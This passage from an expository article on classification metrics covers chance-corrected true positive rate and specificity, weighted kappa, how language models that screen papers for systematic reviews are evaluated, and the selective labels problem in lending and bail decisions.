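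- corrected true positive rate = (TPR − q)/(1 − q) = (t − pq)/[p(1 − q)]
- corrected specificity = [specificity − (1 − q)]/q = (t − pq)/[q(1 − p)].

Corrected specificity equals the chance-corrected precision described earlier. Kappa is a weighted average of the two indices. The weights are p(1 − q), the rate at which a random classifier wrongly rejects people, and q(1 − p), the rate at which it wrongly accepts them:

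κ = [p(1 − q) × corrected TPR + q(1 − p) × corrected specificity] / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)].

Each index multiplied by its weight equals t − pq, so the numerator is 2(t − pq), as in the earlier formula for kappa. For the lender that accepts 400 people, the indices are 0.75 and 0.28 and the weights are 0.12 and 0.32. Its kappa of 0.41 is closer to the corrected specificity because that index has the larger weight.

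Larner (2019), in *Applying Kraemer's Q (Positive Sign Rate)*, calculated the indices for a short cognitive test taken by 755 patients at a clinic in Liverpool, of whom 114 had dementia. At one cutoff the test flagged 39% of patients, with a true positive rate of 91% and a specificity of 71%. Corrected for chance, the true positive rate was 0.86 and the specificity was 0.24. The corrected specificity is low because flagging 39% of patients at random would give a specificity of 61%. Kappa works out at 0.38 and puts about 78% of its weight on specificity, which is odd for a screening test meant to miss few cases.

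Larner also recalculated the indices for other acceptance rates while keeping the true positive rate and specificity fixed. This isn't possible for the same patients, because those two rates and the base rate determine the acceptance rate. At an assumed acceptance rate of 25%, the corrected specificity was −0.17, as though the test did worse than chance. The valid way to study other acceptance rates is to move the cutoff and count again, which Larner does elsewhere in the paper.

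*Weighted kappa* lets the user choose how much each error matters. If w is the weight on wrong rejections and 1 − w the weight on wrong acceptances,

weighted kappa = (t − pq) / [w × p(1 − q) + (1 − w) × q(1 − p)].

w = 1/2 gives ordinary kappa, w = 1 gives the chance-corrected true positive rate, and w = 0 gives the chance-corrected specificity. If a wrong rejection is c times as bad as a wrong acceptance, w is c/(1 + c).

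Warrens (2011), in *Chance-corrected measures for 2x2 tables that coincide with weighted kappa*, traces the measure to work by Spitzer, Cohen and others in 1967. He proves that a large family of measures, including accuracy and F1, become versions of it when corrected for chance. He introduces the weight as the importance of false negatives but later treats a weight of 1 as ignoring them, so anyone copying the formula should check which error the weight applies to. Cohen's 1968 "weighted kappa" is a different measure, meant for ordered categories.

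Weighted kappa is the fraction by which a classifier reduces costs compared with a random classifier that has the same acceptance rate.

| | 100 accepted | 200 accepted | 400 accepted | 600 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected true positive rate | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Corrected specificity | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Kappa | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Weighted kappa, cost ratio 4 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
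| Weighted kappa, cost ratio 10 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

At a cost ratio of 4, weighted kappa equals J. This happens whenever w = 1 − p, because the denominator then becomes p(1 − p).

The classifier with the highest weighted kappa doesn't always have the lowest total cost. At a ratio of 10, weighted kappa is highest when the lender accepts 400 people, although accepting 600 costs slightly less (510 against 530). A random classifier would cost 1,520 if it accepted 400 people and 1,280 if it accepted 600, so there is more cost to remove at 400. If the costs are known and the lender is free to choose its acceptance rate, it should compare total costs. Weighted kappa is more useful for judging how much the scores save at a given acceptance rate.

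### Language models that screen papers

Missed cases are especially serious in systematic reviews, which try to find and combine every relevant study on a question. A database search can return thousands of papers, of which only a few per cent are relevant, and reviewers first sort them by title and abstract. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2026), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, examined 29 papers that tested language models on this task. Seventeen reported accuracy, three reported the Matthews correlation, and seven gave full confusion tables. Five claimed that the models saved work, but none of the five accounted for the consequences of missing relevant papers. Madeyski and colleagues found some of the 29 papers through informal searches, so these counts are only a rough guide to the field.

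Madeyski and colleagues consider accuracy misleading when screening papers for a review. In one review of about 4,500 papers, 172 were relevant. The model Gemma 7B found none of them, but its accuracy was 96.2% and its specificity was perfect. They also warn that rare positives distort precision and F1, and they see no use for the adjusted kappa, which is accuracy on another scale.

They recommend reporting the share of relevant papers that the model misses, the Matthews correlation, and a new weighted Matthews correlation. The weighted version counts each relevant paper several times, ten by default, before applying the usual formula.

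Their largest test used existing results from nine language models on 24 software engineering reviews, with 34,528 papers in all. The Matthews correlation was undefined for two reviews that contained only relevant papers. In 12 of the other 22, different models scored highest on the weighted and unweighted versions. The table shows three models on a review with 9,695 papers, 515 of them relevant. The kappas and total costs are calculated from the published counts.

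| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 402 | 620 | 2,228 |
| Relevant papers lost | 63.3% | 43.9% | 5.8% |
| Accuracy | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.817 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Weighted Matthews correlation | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Total cost, cost ratio 10 | 3,473 | 2,591 | 2,043 |

Rejecting every paper would give an accuracy of 0.947, higher than that of any of the three models. GPT-4.1 mini has the highest kappa, although it misses almost half of the relevant papers. GPT-4o has the lowest because it accepts more than four times as many papers as are relevant. Kappa's condition that both kinds of error matter equally clearly fails here.

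The model with the highest weighted Matthews correlation here also has the lowest weighted error total (wrong acceptances plus missed papers times their weight), but this isn't always so. Madeyski and colleagues argue that treating a missed paper as just three times as bad as a wasted check is enough to change the choice of model in most of the reviews where the two versions disagree. That is true of their measure, but the error total can require a higher weight. GPT-4o finds 196 more relevant papers than GPT-4.1 mini and wrongly accepts 1,412 more, so its error total is lower only if a missed paper is more than 7.2 times as bad as a wrong acceptance. Its weighted Matthews correlation is already higher at a weight of about 3.3. At a weight of 5 it is still higher, although GPT-4o's error total is 1,893 and GPT-4.1 mini's is 1,461.

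Another of their examples has the same problem. They compare a strict and a lenient threshold for one model and find total costs of 177 and 175, but weighted correlations of 0.33 and 0.20. They defend the large gap by noting that the strict threshold correctly excludes 18 more papers. But the lenient threshold wrongly accepts those same 18 papers, and the total cost already includes those errors.

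Madeyski and colleagues say they have no independent reason for choosing a weight of 10. They suggest asking the people who will use the review how bad a missed paper would be, or trying several weights to see whether the ranking changes.

They also think kappa is appropriate only when neither set of labels is authoritative, and they object to reporting it alongside measures that assume a correct answer. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting accuracy and kappa together. The objection seems too strict, because both are calculated from the same four counts, and a reviewer's decision that a paper is relevant is itself a judgment.

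### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

All the calculations so far assume that every applicant's label is known. A real lender learns only whether the applicants it accepts repay. If it accepts 200 of 1,000 applicants and 130 repay, it knows its precision is 65%, but it doesn't know the base rate. Its kappa would be 0.75 if everyone it rejected would have defaulted and −0.15 if they would all have repaid.

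Testing only on the 200 accepted people doesn't solve this. The old classifier accepted all of them, so its kappa within that group is 0. A new classifier would be tested on a group in which 65% are qualified, compared with 20% of all applicants.

Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). One of their examples is bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have failed to appear in court. Their method, *contraction*, makes use of differences in leniency between decision-makers.

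The method can be applied to loans as well. Suppose a bank randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each of two loan officers. The lenient officer accepts 600 people. The strict officer accepts 400, of whom 150 repay. To test a new classifier at the strict officer's acceptance rate, the bank would

1. take the 600 people whom the lenient officer accepted, since it knows whether each of them repaid;
2. rank them by the new classifier's score;
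3. reject the 200 with the lowest scores, leaving 400;
4. count how many of those 400 repaid.

If 165 repaid, the classifier did better than the strict officer at the same acceptance rate. The bank can calculate the difference in accuracy without knowing the base rate, p. Accuracy is 1 − p − q + 2t, and p and q are about the same for both, so the classifier's accuracy is higher by 2 × (0.165 − 0.150), or three percentage points. The bank would need to know p to calculate the difference in kappa, because kappa's denominator depends on it.

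Contraction never has to guess a missing outcome, so it can be used even when judges or loan officers rely on information that the data don't record. But it has other requirements and limits:

- The decision-makers must receive similar cases, which random assignment ensures on average.
- It can't test acceptance rates above that of the most lenient decision-maker, which is 60% in the example.
- The most lenient decision-maker must have handled enough cases to give a reliable count.
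- The classifier chooses only among people whom the lenient officer already accepted. On its own, it might have accepted some of the 400 people the officer rejected, so the result applies to the officer and the classifier working together. It applies to the classifier alone only if the classifier would have rejected those 400 people too.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used differences in leniency between judges to compare their bail decisions with an algorithm's. In one simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Such a simulation releases some defendants whom judges jailed, so it also needs assumptions about what those defendants would have done if released. A later bail study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova,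 Dobbie and Yang, 2023), found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

Other methods try to fill in the missing outcomes or correct for them statistically. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that standard corrections fail when some applicants have no real chance of being accepted, because there are no similar accepted applicants to learn from. One remedy is to assume that applicants whom several experts consistently reject are unqualified. This could favour classifiers that imitate the experts, including their shared mistakes.

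*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and proposes a more formal analysis of differences between decision-makers. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) describes a further complication in lending, where applicants can turn down a loan offer, perhaps for private reasons that also affect whether they would repay.

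*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method for filling in missing outcomes depends on assumptions nobody can verify. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers only by assuming that the recorded data account for who was selected and that everyone had some chance of selection. Without those assumptions, it can give only a range in some cases. A lender that can afford it could accept a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and see how many repay.

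### What to report beside the score

No single score shows why one classifier did better than another. Anyone who publishes one should also give

- the confusion table, as counts, so that readers can calculate other measures or apply their own costs;
- the base rate and the acceptance rate;
- the accuracy of always giving the more common answer;
- a confidence interval.

Language models sometimes refuse to answer or give an invalid answer, so a report should state how often this happened and how the researchers counted those cases. Madeyski and colleagues would count a paper without a valid answer as accepted, because a person will have to look at it. Rao and Callison-Burch describe three other treatments: leaving the cases out, counting them as negative, or making them a third category. Leaving them out can make a model look better than it is. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that a kappa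 of 0.7 from a model that declined to judge 40% of cases isn't comparable with the same kappa from one that declined 5%.

A report that combines several tasks should say whether it pooled the counts or averaged the kappas. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, a model has a kappa of 0.9 on a common criterion and 0.2 on a rare one. The average is 0.55, but pooling the counts gives a kappa above 0.8.

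Researchers should also explain what the confidence interval covers. Madeyski and colleagues note that if a test includes every paper in a review, the result for that review has no sampling error. Researchers still need an interval to say how well the model would do on other reviews, and that interval should reflect how much the results vary between reviews.
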